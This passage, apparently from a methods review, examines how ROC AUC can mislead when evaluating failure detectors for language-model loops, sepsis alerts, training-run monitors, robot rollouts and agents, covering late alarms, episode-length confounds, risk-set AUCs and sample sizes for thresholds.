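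None of the rules that measured repetition or the model's confidence warned much more often than alarms raised at random tokens. That isn't surprising, because the text starts to repeat only after the loop has completed its first cycle.

For loops, though, an alarm before the loop starts may be worth little more than one soon after. The median loop on Mistral ran for almost 3,700 tokens before it hit the limit, so stopping it 108 tokens after it began would still avoid about 97% of the useless text. The worst choice for someone who mainly wants to save computation would be the length rule, which saves none, but choosing by ROC AUC alone would select that rule on two of the three models.

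### The Epic sepsis model

Late alarms matter more in hospitals, where early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, developed a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They reduced each stay to its highest score, as robotics researchers do with rollouts, and then repeated the analysis without the later predictions.

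| Predictions included | ROC AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Recall and precision were measured at the hospital's alert threshold. The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Most of its apparent accuracy came from predictions made too late to give doctors new information.

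Excluding late predictions also changed which model ranked first. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders. Epic's model had a slightly higher AUC than the simple model for predictions made before the criteria were met (0.62 against 0.60), but a lower one for predictions made before treatment (0.47 against 0.51). Neither model did well enough before treatment for the reversal to matter to a hospital.

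The table may exaggerate how poor the early predictions were. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. If the highest score for patients without sepsis was taken from their whole stay, they had many more chances to get a high one, which would lower ROC AUC. The simple model's drop from 0.60 to 0.51 also suggests that part of the decline was unrelated to treatment orders. Kamran and colleagues attribute some of the decline to having less data early in a stay.

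*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also suggests that the original model's alarms came late. The median lead time in two county emergency departments was 0 minutes.

Epic's second version did much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits across four health systems. Its ROC AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before the criteria were met, and still 0.80 to 0.90 when they excluded predictions made after doctors had shown signs of recognising sepsis. A detector can therefore have a high ROC AUC without relying on late predictions.

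But even with this stricter ROC AUC, a higher score didn't mean an earlier warning. In Michigan, where the ROC AUC was lowest at 0.80, the median alarm for a caught case came 7.1 hours before doctors recognised sepsis, compared with 3.2 hours at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the ROC AUC was highest at 0.90. One likely reason is that sepsis tended to begin later in the stay in Michigan, which left more time for a warning.

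### Monitors of training runs

A language model's training can also fail partway, for example if the loss jumps and never recovers. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors could predict such failures from the logs of 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones. In one test, the researchers gave each monitor a stretch of the log that ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the planned run before the failure. They matched each failed run with two healthy ones and used the same stretch of all three. This avoids the unequal comparison that may have affected the sepsis study, and it means ROC AUC measures how well a monitor warns at a particular lead time.

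In a second test, the monitors checked each run at up to four points, with thresholds set to allow about one false alarm per five healthy runs. The last two columns of the table show the results, with lead times given as fractions of the planned run.

| Monitor | ROC AUC, 2% ahead | ROC AUC, 10% ahead | Failures caught | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.74 | 0.65 | 22% | 6% |
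| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 36% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 29% | 8% |
| Decision trees on curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.65 | 41% | 60% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest ROC AUC just before the failure but caught only about half as many failures as the decision trees. The differences in ROC AUC are well within sampling error, so the trees may have been just as good at ranking. Even so, the ROC AUCs did not show how differently the monitors would perform with a fixed threshold. The trees in the second test predicted whether the run would fail at any later point, which may help explain their long lead time.

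Long lead times are useful only if false alarms don't cancel the benefit. If a team had stopped every run at the trees' first alarm, it would have saved 20% of the planned training per failed run, on average, and cut off 17% per healthy run. With 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, the team would have avoided about 20 full runs' worth of failing training but lost about 34 runs' worth of healthy training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no monitor reliably catches failures in advance. One simple threshold rule caught 51% of them, but the researchers had used the same quantity to label 38 of the 100 failures.

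*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives a more optimistic account, in which most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps ahead. These signs include spikes in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly each step pushes on the model's weights. Both accounts can be true if healthy runs often show the same signs. In Zhao and colleagues' second test, a rule based on the gradient norm caught 30% of failures. In the large pretraining runs of *K2-Horizon* (2026), the gradient norm gave useful warning of loss spikes only in the ten steps before them.

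The detector with the higher ROC AUC also warned of more spikes in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026), a study of loss spikes in a transformer learning modular addition. Monitoring the minimum loss had a ROC AUC of 0.946 and gave advance warning of all 23 spikes. A measure based on the gradient norm had a ROC AUC of 0.726, which is 0.22 lower, but it missed only three spikes and had a similar rate of false alarms. The study counted a stretch of the log as positive only if it ended within a set interval before a spike, so ROC AUC again measured advance warning.

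### How far loops stand for other failures

ROC AUC computed from each run's highest score can be least informative about early warning when much of a failed run comes after the failure begins. The median loop on Apertus took up about 80% of the response, so a detector had thousands of tokens in which to reach its highest score after the loop began. If a run ended the moment it failed, every score would come before the failure, and the same ROC AUC would measure warning. Robot runs can be anywhere between these extremes. An arm that gets stuck may keep trying until time runs out, while an operator may stop the robot as soon as it drops a glass.

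Loops are also unusually easy to recognise once the response is finished, so in most of De Negri and colleagues' comparisons the ROC AUCs differ only in the third or fourth decimal place. Failures of language-model agents are harder to recognise. In *StopLoss* (2026), a trained monitor had a ROC AUC of about 0.64 after an agent's first five tool calls, and a rule that only counted tool calls stayed near chance, between 0.47 and 0.53. Scores this low leave room for a large gain in ROC AUC, which could well bring better warnings too.

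When ROC AUCs are well below 1, ranking detectors by them may not show which ones warn early. For example, the robot detector ActProbe ranked well by ROC AUC in *FailureSpot* but had low early recall in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, though those tests mostly used different tasks. De Negri and colleagues leave other language-model failures, such as harmful content and invented names, to future work.

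Even the early warnings of loops may partly reflect the length of the response. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a typical healthy response would have ended, so a probe could warn of many of them by detecting only that the response was already long. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes gave high scores more often as healthy responses got longer. To measure how much of the warning comes from length, they would need to compare each looping response, before the loop begins, with healthy responses still running at the same token.

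## How much of a high ROC AUC comes from episode length?

On many robot benchmarks, episode length alone is enough for a perfect ROC AUC. The simulator stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failing rollout runs until the step limit. Failed rollouts are therefore longer, and a detector that only counts steps can tell them from successes. On such a benchmark, a real detector's ROC AUC may partly or entirely reflect length.

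### How length gets into the score

A running sum depends directly on rollout length. If a detector outputs the same positive number at every step, its sum is larger in a longer rollout, and its ROC AUC is 1 whenever every failed rollout is longer than every successful one.

Scoring each rollout by its highest step score also favours long rollouts, because they have more chances to produce a high score. Suppose a detector outputs random noise, each success lasts 13 steps and each failure lasts 28. In a pair of one success and one failure, the highest of the 41 scores is equally likely to come from any step. It comes from the failure with probability 28/41, so the detector's ROC AUC is about 0.68. Real scores usually change slowly from step to step, which can weaken this effect.

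Those lengths come from *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), in which Li, Tan and colleagues ran the robot model OpenVLA-OFT 500 times on LIBERO-Spatial, a benchmark of ten simulated tasks in which a robot puts a bowl on a plate. Successes took a median of 13 planning steps, and failures took a median of 28. As a failure detector, the number of planning steps had a ROC AUC of 1.000.

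The researchers also computed four failure scores, each based on how much the robot's planned movements vary. The table shows their ROC AUCs over the whole rollout and over the first five planning steps, which every rollout reached.

| What the score compares | Whole rollout | First five planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Plans for slightly altered camera images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
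| Plans after adding noise to the activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Length probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Five planning steps are less than half of a typical successful episode, and a robot that will drop the bowl later may still be doing fine at that point. The values in the last column are imprecise because only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed. All their confidence intervals include 0.5.

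*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) gives cleaner evidence from the related problem of finding bad examples in a robot's training data. In 64 of 80 demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl. The arm then kept moving until the 500-step limit, while the 16 good demonstrations ended after about 325 steps. Bedi computed several quality scores on the full recordings, then again after cutting every recording to 324 steps.

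Five scores had a ROC AUC of 1.000 before the cut. After it, they ranged from 0.440, for a measure of how unusual the movements were, to 0.761, for a combination of smoothness and gripper timing. The ROC AUC for path length fell to 0.500. In 91% of the bad demonstrations, the gripper had already opened by step 324, so the cut removed the difference in length but left most of the defects in the data. The ROC AUC of a score based only on when the gripper opened fell much less, from 0.957 to 0.804.

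*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in 1,562 rollouts of two robot models on LIBERO tasks. All 262 failures ran to the limit of 220 steps, and a step counter had a ROC AUC of 1.000 in every test. One monitor measures the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between planning steps. Its ROC AUC was 0.979 on whole rollouts but 0.637 on only an early part of each rollout, with the same length for every rollout of a task. Some of this drop may come from lost evidence, since a robot can get stuck after the early part ends.

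### How well a clock can do

In *EgoOddball*, Li and colleagues derive the highest balanced accuracy that any step counter, or clock, can reach. If an alarm depends only on the step number, it comes right after the same step $\tau$ in every rollout that lasts that long. The clock therefore catches the failures that last longer than $\tau$ and raises false alarms on the successes that do. Let $L_{\text{fail}}(\tau)$ be the share of failures that last at most $\tau$ steps, and $L_{\text{succ}}(\tau)$ the share of successes that do. Recall is $1 - L_{\text{fail}}(\tau)$, and the share of successes without an alarm is $L_{\text{succ}}(\tau)$, so the best balanced accuracy is

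$$\max_\tau \frac{1 + L_{\text{succ}}(\tau) - L_{\text{fail}}(\tau)}{2}.$$

Suppose five successful episodes last 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 steps. Two failed episodes run to the 100-step limit, and an operator stops a third after 55 steps.

| Alarm right after step | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3/3 | 1/5 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 3/3 | 3/5 | 0.80 |
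| 60 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 0.73 |
| 90 | 2/3 | 5/5 | 0.83 |

The ceiling is 0.83, reached when the alarm goes off after step 90. The clock's ROC AUC is 13/15, or 0.87, because the two longest failures last longer than all five successes and the third lasts longer than three of them. If all three failures had run to the limit, both the ceiling and the ROC AUC would be 1.

Computing this ceiling requires only the lengths and outcomes of the rollouts, not a detector's scores. The ceiling applies only to detectors that rely solely on elapsed time, so a detector that uses sensors can exceed it.

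A clock's user wouldn't know the best alarm step in advance, so Li and colleagues also tested a clock with a threshold set from earlier successful rollouts. They used the same five tasks, calibration and alarm rules as for Römer and colleagues' detector. The table shows balanced accuracies. The last column includes only rollouts still running after a quarter of the task's maximum length and counts only alarms raised by then, so any clock gets 0.50.

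| Task | Römer and colleagues' detector | Calibrated clock | Clock's ceiling | Detector at a quarter of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Stacking | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PushT | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Pretzel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| PushChair | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | too few successes |

The clock matched or beat the detector on four of the five tasks, although Pretzel and PushChair had only 20 test rollouts each. On Stacking, the clock's calibrated threshold was so late that it never raised an alarm, even though an earlier threshold would have separated failures from successes almost perfectly.

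The largest gap was on PushT, where the clock scored 0.971 and the detector 0.712. Every failure there ran to the 38-step limit. Both caught nearly all the failures, but the detector raised false alarms on 56% of successes and the clock on 6%.

This doesn't mean that the detector was acting as a clock. If it had been, most of its alarms on PushT would have come after successful rollouts normally finish, but only about 21% of its correct alarms came that late. The clock's score shows how easy the test was for a method with no sensors, which makes a balanced accuracy of 0.71 much less impressive.

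### Changing only the stopping rule

To isolate the effect of episode length, Li and colleagues ran the robot model GR00T N1.7 on four simulated tasks and let every rollout continue for a fixed time, whether or not the robot succeeded. They measured the clock's balanced accuracy on these 816 rollouts, then cut each successful rollout at the moment of success and measured it again. It rose from 0.500 to 0.965. After the cut, the clock detected every failure and raised false alarms on 7% of successes.

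The researchers acknowledge that the experiment's design nearly guaranteed this result. Every failure lasts until the end by definition, and the clock's threshold comes from the lengths of successes. The experiment mainly confirms that successes usually came well before the time limit. But the robot and its movements were identical in both conditions, so the whole gain of 0.465 came from stopping episodes at success.

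They also computed the clock's ceiling for 25 sets of rollouts that other researchers had released, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. Of those 21 sets, 14 are versions of PushT, so the count overstates how many different tasks have the problem. In the other four sets, many or all successful rollouts also ran to the limit, and the ceiling was between 0.50 and 0.62.

Thirteen of the PushT sets came from Sentinel, which introduced the STAC detector. On the ten that had detector scores, the calibrated clock had a balanced accuracy between 0.89 and 1.00, and no version of STAC was clearly better. When Li and colleagues looked only at rollouts still running after a quarter of the maximum length, STAC's balanced accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.63.

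The simplest remedy is to run every rollout for the same length of time. This takes extra robot or simulator time, and scores after the task is complete then also count. A robot that has finished might knock over the object it had just placed, and a detector that reacted to this would get a false positive.

### Cutting rollouts to the same length

If the rollouts stopped at success, researchers can still truncate the longer ones afterward. *SAFE* did this for its LIBERO results, cutting every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one. Its SimplerEnv and real-robot rollouts didn't need cutting, because all rollouts of a task ran for the same time regardless of outcome. Counting steps within a task therefore can't explain SAFE's ROC AUCs.

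Li and colleagues measured the effect of the cut on 500 LIBERO rollouts of π0-FAST that the SAFE researchers had released. A score based on the robot model's least probable output token had a ROC AUC of 0.88 on full rollouts and 0.63 after the cut. A score based on the highest token entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.54.

The cut also discards evidence, which could explain some of these drops. But when the researchers compared only rollouts still running halfway to the limit, by which point the detectors had seen more, the two scores were only 0.63 and 0.58. This suggests that most of the original advantage came from length, unless the useful evidence appears even later.

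The fastest success determines how much evidence the cut discards, so one unusually quick success can remove most of every other rollout of the task. On four of Römer and colleagues' five tasks, the shortest rollout was only 16 to 24% of the maximum length. A detector of dropped objects could do badly on the part that was kept because the robot hadn't picked anything up yet.

Cutting rollouts to the shortest length for each task also leaves differences in length between tasks. Suppose the shortest rollout takes 60 steps on task A and 40 on task B, and the robot fails 80 of 100 attempts at A and 20 of 100 at B. After the cut, a clock gives every attempt at A a score of 60 and every attempt at B a score of 40. It correctly ranks the 64% of failure-success pairs in which the failure is from A and the success is from B. Another 32% of pairs come from the same task and are ties, which count as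 half. The pooled ROC AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80, although the clock can't separate any two attempts at the same task.

On the π0-FAST rollouts, the clock still had a pooled ROC AUC of 0.59 after the cut. Much of this came from one task on which all 50 attempts failed, so even the shortest rollout ran to the limit. Without that task, the clock's ROC AUC was 0.45. Li and colleagues then scored each rollout by its task's failure rate, which they estimated from other rollouts. These scores used no information about the individual attempt, yet their pooled ROC AUC was 0.84. Li and colleagues didn't rerun the SAFE detector, so we can't tell from their check how much of its LIBERO results comes from differences between tasks.

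The same problem occurs with agents that write software. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that had a ROC AUC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software-repair tasks. It used only properties of the task and made its prediction before the agent started, yet many systems that watch the agent work do no better.

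Evaluators can remove this effect by computing ROC AUC separately for each task and averaging the results, but that requires enough failures and successes on every task. Only seven of the ten LIBERO tasks had at least five of each.

### Comparing rollouts that are still running

Cutting every rollout early makes it impossible to test later detection. Medical statisticians avoid a similar problem by choosing a fixed time and comparing only the patients still under observation. For robots, the rollouts still running after step $L$ form the risk set at that step. If $\bar{s}_i(L)$ is the highest score in rollout $i$ up to step $L$, then

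$$\text{ROC AUC}_L = P\big(\bar{s}_i(L) > \bar{s}_j(L)\big),$$

where $i$ is a random failure and $j$ a random success from the risk set, and ties count as half. All these rollouts have lasted equally long by step $L$, so a clock gives them the same score and gets exactly 0.5.

In the example with eight rollouts, the risk set at step 45 excludes the successes that ended at 30 and 40 steps. The remaining three successes and three failures form nine pairs instead of fifteen. A detector would have to rank these pairs using only the scores from the first 45 steps.

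Risk sets can show that a detector's score has information beyond episode length, even when a clock has a higher ROC AUC on whole rollouts. In the GR00T experiment, Li and colleagues scored each rollout by how different its camera images were from those of earlier successes. When rollouts stopped at success, this image score had a ROC AUC of 0.905 and the clock had 1.000. Among rollouts still running at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the time limit, the image score had ROC AUCs of 0.731, 0.759 and 0.682. It was therefore useful at all three points, though less so than one would infer from 0.905.

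The researchers also used risk sets to test how much camera images add to a prediction. In 1,248 new rollouts on two of the tasks, they compared a predictor that used the robot's position and movements with one that also used an image score. Adding the score raised ROC AUC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain. The image score was therefore of little use to someone who already had the movements. This doesn't mean that images are unimportant, because the movements already reflect what the robot model takes from its cameras.

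The best detector can depend on the planning step. Li, Tan and colleagues computed ROC AUC for the risk set at each planning step in a harder version of LIBERO-Spatial with an extra mug on the table, where 51 of 500 rollouts failed. From the first to the seventh step, the score based on reworded instructions had an ROC AUC of about 0.60 to 0.62, while the other three scores were close to chance. By the twelfth step, the scores based on activation noise and successive plans had overtaken it and reached 0.70 to 0.79. A robot that needs a long time to recover might still do better with the score based on reworded instructions, which gives a weaker signal but gives it earlier.

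The AUC within each risk set therefore measures how well a detector works on rollouts that have lasted a certain time. AUCs from different risk sets aren't directly comparable, because both the rollouts and the amount of evidence change. The successes in late risk sets are mainly slow ones, which may look more like failures than fast ones do.

Risk sets can also become very small. In Sentinel's recordings of PushChair, two of the ten successes were still running after a quarter of the maximum episode length. Li and colleagues reported no result when fewer than five successes or five failures remained. That rule avoids unreliable numbers, but it means risk sets can't be used for the later part of tasks that the robot normally completes quickly.

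On the Sorting task, Li and colleagues ranked five detectors and the clock by balanced accuracy, first over the whole rollout and then at a quarter of the maximum length. Of the 15 pairs, 14 switched order between the two rankings. But when they left out the clock, the result was too uncertain to establish that the ranking of the five detectors had reversed.

Even when rollouts are compared at the same fraction of their own length, a detector can still use elapsed time to tell failures from successes. Halfway through a success of 100 steps and a failure of 220, the robot has taken 50 steps in one and 110 in the other. The fraction also can't be computed during a live run, because the run's final length isn't known yet. *Last Step Matters* (2026) uses such fractions to study language-model agents. The agents' stated confidence at the final step had a mean ROC AUC of 0.85, but the paper concludes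 that uncertainty early in a run doesn't predict failure. That conclusion isn't undermined by any remaining length information, which would have made early prediction look easier.

*ActProbe* (2026) reports a similar rise for its robot detector. With OpenVLA on LIBERO, ROC AUC was 76.5% after a quarter of the rollout, 84.4% after half and 98.0% over the whole rollout. Such a rise could come from more evidence of failure, a greater difference in length, or both. Comparing the detector with a clock at each point would help separate these causes.

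### Long answers and long agent runs

Wrong answers from language models also tend to be longer, even though no simulator stops the model when it reaches the right answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors.

*U-Space* (2026) measured how well the length of a model's reasoning predicts errors on four sets of questions. Length had an average ROC AUC of 68.6%, almost the same as that of a trained detector called Feature-Gaps (68.8%). After the researchers controlled for length, Feature-Gaps fell to 52.4%. Their own detector, U-LENS, lost only 1.8 points, so most of its performance did not come from length.

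When length predicts errors in a data set, it doesn't necessarily inflate every detector's ROC AUC. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth, but the researchers found no consistent relationship between length and the uncertainty scores they tested. Within each fifth, length predicted hallucinations only slightly better than chance, with an average ROC AUC of 0.54 to 0.57.

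Agents also tend to take longer when they fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of three coding agents were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark, and that their lengths varied more. Because the lengths of failed and successful runs overlap this much, a detector that uses only elapsed time would do much worse than on LIBERO, but it would still be a useful baseline.

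The length of a finished answer is trivial to measure and is fair evidence of failure. A detector that predicts failure only as well as length does may still have a respectable ROC AUC, but a user gains little by running it.

### When elapsed time is useful

Li and colleagues consider it fair to use a clock, because an operator knows how long the robot has been running. If nearly all successes finish within 60 steps, a robot still working at step 90 probably needs help. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) uses a timer this way to trigger a recovery movement. The timer goes off at 1.2 times the step by which three-quarters of successful rollouts have finished, or at step 100 if that is later.

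A clock can only raise an alarm after most successes are over, so its alarms come late. Time-weighted accuracy penalises late alarms, and the calibrated clock never scored significantly higher than Römer and colleagues' detector by that measure. With the best possible alarm step, a clock could have scored slightly higher on two of the five tasks, 0.646 against 0.617 on Stacking and 0.570 against 0.554 on PushT. But finding those steps requires knowing the lengths of the test rollouts.

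Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues estimated the benefit of late alarms if each one makes the robot stop, reset and start again. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the time a typical successful rollout takes. A clock that stopped OpenVLA-OFT at step 168 gave a penalty per completed task 0.004 higher than never intervening, a difference well within sampling error. The clock's ranking was perfect, but stopping a failure at step 168 saved only the last 52 steps, which reduced the penalty by about 0.05. A single false alarm would have offset the reduction from more than 20 failures.

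The monitor that checks for lack of movement did worse, even though it raised its alarms earlier. It caught 88% of failures, at step 133 on average, and saved about 0.09 per failure caught. But a false alarm cost about 1.24, because the robot had to be reset and try again, and the new attempt could also fail. Since there were about six successes for every failure, the monitor would have reduced the overall cost only if it raised false alarms on fewer than 1.0% of successes. It raised them on 7.25%, which made each completed task cost 0.08 more than with no monitor. These figures depend on the assumed costs and would be different if failures damaged the robot.

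Stopping a hopeless attempt is also less valuable than rescuing one that could still succeed. To find out when a rescue was possible, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state at every planning step and restarted the robot several times from each saved state. In 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures, they found a point from which the robot had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding if it just continued. They found such a point in 33 of the failures when they used a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, released any object it was holding and backed away before trying again.

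The last such point came at a median of step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the scripted recovery. Successful rollouts took a median of 97 steps, so a clock that raised an alarm only after most of them had finished would usually be too late to rescue the rest.

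## How much data, and what labels, each metric needs

Many tests of failure detectors include only a few dozen failures, and some include fewer than ten. The best practical argument for ROC AUC is that it uses such small samples well, because it compares every failure with every success. Recall at one threshold counts only how many failures scored above the threshold, and a threshold set to meet a strict limit on false alarms depends on the few successes with the highest scores.

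### The standard error of ROC AUC

If a robot fails in 10 of 500 rollouts, there are 4,900 pairs of one failure and one success. The pairs aren't independent, since a single unusual failure appears in 490 of them. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that allows for this. For an area $A$ with $m$ failures and $n$ successes,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}.$$

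$Q_1$ is the chance that two random failures both outscore a random success, and $Q_2$ is the chance that a random failure outscores two random successes. Researchers can estimate both from their data. For planning a study before collecting data, Hanley and McNeil suggest $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$, where $A$ is the area under the curve. These formulas are exact if the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions. When $A$ is 0.85, $Q_1$ is 0.739 and $Q_2$ is 0.781.

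| Failures | Successes | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 490 | 4,900 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 0.025 |
| 250 | 250 | 62,500 | 0.017 |

With ten failures, increasing the number of successes from 10 to 490 lowers the standard error of the AUC only from 0.090 to 0.077, and adding a million more would leave it at about 0.077. The 4,900 pairs of one failure and one success provide as much information as about 22 independent pairs.

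Using each run in many pairs is still better than using it in only one, which would give ten pairs. In Hanley and McNeil's example with 109 CT images, comparing every abnormal image with every normal one was about as precise as showing a reader 100 separate pairs, which would take 200 images.

For the robot with ten failures, the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side runs from 0.70 to 1.00. The upper end is too optimistic, because estimates near 1 tend to err towards 0.5. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval when the area is high and the sample is small.

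Their planning formula can also overstate the uncertainty when failures are rare. One of Beam's simulations had 100 positives among 10,000 cases and a true area of 0.95. In it, 95% of estimates fell between 0.929 and 0.967, while the formula gave a range of 0.92 to 0.98. If scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the standard error for the robot with ten failures would be 0.060 instead of 0.077.

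Comparing two detectors takes more data than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.900 requires a separate sample of 176 failures and 176 successes for each detector. Robotics researchers usually run all their detectors on the same rollouts. This requires fewer runs because an unusual rollout tends to affect every detector's score, and a paired test takes this into account.

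### Recall and average precision with ten failures

If a detector catches 8 of 10 failures, its recall is 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.97. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 0.71 to 0.87. Both are Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are calculated from exact binomial probabilities.

The textbook shortcut, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts $1.96\sqrt{R(1-R)/m}$ from the recall $R$, where $m$ is the number of failures. For 8 of 10 it gives 0.55 to 1.05, but recall cannot exceed 1. If the detector catches all ten, the Wald interval shrinks to a single point at 1, and so does a simple bootstrap, which resamples the observed failures. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is 0.69 to 1. In simulations reported in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), the Wald interval and simple bootstrap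 were the least accurate methods. The Clopper-Pearson interval did better, as did the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards one half when the sample is small.

The interval for recall is much wider than the one for ROC AUC, but recall also changes more when the detector improves, so comparing the widths alone exaggerates ROC AUC's advantage. Suppose the scores are again normally distributed with equal spread, and the detector has a ROC AUC of 0.85. Its recall at a 5% false-positive rate is then 0.43. With ten failures, the standard error is about 0.16 for recall and 0.06 for ROC AUC. An improvement that adds 0.01 to ROC AUC adds about 0.024 to recall. When each standard error is divided by the change in its metric, recall is only about 10% noisier than ROC AUC at a 5% false-positive rate and about a third noisier at 1%.

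Beam makes the same kind of conversion for AUPRC, using 69,973 hospital records of diabetes patients, 9% of whom returned within 30 days. The 95% interval was slightly narrower for AUPRC (0.160 to 0.173) than for ROC AUC (0.639 to 0.654). But AUPRC changed less as the predictions improved, so its interval was 0.025 wide when converted to the ROC AUC scale, compared with 0.014 for ROC AUC itself.

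To test whether this affects model choice, Beam repeatedly picked the best of six candidates on a small validation set and checked the choice on a much larger test set. Selecting by ROC AUC and selecting by AUPRC gave different models in 218 of 499 trials. In those trials, the model selected by ROC AUC had the higher ROC AUC on the test set 67% of the time and the higher AUPRC 61% of the time. The average gains were only 0.0037 in ROC AUC and 0.0017 in AUPRC. Someone choosing between similar models would lose little by using AUPRC, at least on data like these.

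One high-scoring success can cut average precision sharply, as in the eight-rollout example, especially when failures are few. If one success outscores every failure and the other 489 successes score below them all, average precision is 0.80 with ten failures and 0.96 with 100, while ROC AUC is 0.998 in both cases. However, Beam found that AUPRC was more sensitive only for excellent classifiers, both in the larger simulation and with just ten positives among 1,000 cases.

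Estimating precision in real use also requires an estimate of prevalence. Ten failures in 500 runs are compatible with a prevalence from about 1% to 3.7%. Even if a detector's recall were known to be exactly 0.90 and its false-positive rate exactly 0.05, its precision could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%.

### How many successes a threshold needs

A team that promises a false-positive rate of at most 5% needs enough successful runs to support the promise. The safest threshold it can take from its data is the highest score among $n$ successes. The true false-positive rate exceeds a budget $\alpha$ only if none of the $n$ runs came from the highest-scoring share $\alpha$ of all successes, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. To be 95% confident of staying within the budget, the team needs $(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05$, or

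$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

| False-alarm budget | Independent successes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The requirement is roughly $3/\alpha$, so a budget ten times stricter takes ten times as many runs. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) derives this minimum as part of a general method for limiting false positives. It also simulates the more common practice of choosing the threshold at which 5% of the observed negatives raise an alarm. The true false positive rate exceeded 5% in about half of the 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 cases.

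Collecting only the minimum of 59 successes lowers recall, because the threshold has to be the highest of their scores. The actual false-positive rate then averages only 1/60, or 1.7%. For refusals, Gao had 372 calibration cases and could use the twelfth-highest score, which gives an average rate of 3.2%.

Gao also tested detectors that predicted the task failures of an agent using customer-management software through a web browser. The activation detector had a ROC AUC of 0.874, which can be used to rank it against other detectors. But the calibration data contained successes from only 23 independent task templates, fewer than the 29 needed to certify a false-alarm limit of even 10%, so Gao set no threshold.

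### Repeated attempts at the same task

Those 23 templates contained more than 23 successful actions, but Gao was right not to count each action as a separate case. The calculation above assumes that runs are independent, but attempts at the same task tend to get similar scores.

Suppose a team runs a robot ten times on each of six tasks, and all 60 attempts succeed. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the team has only six independent scores, not the required 59. The chance that a threshold at the highest score exceeds the 5% budget on new tasks is then $0.95^6$, or 74%, instead of the roughly 5% it would be with 59 independent scores.

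Real attempts fall between these extremes. A common correction divides the number of attempts by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of attempts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 60 attempts carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Anglin studied the same problem with several texts by each writer and found that accurate intervals need both this kind of correction and one for the small number of writers.

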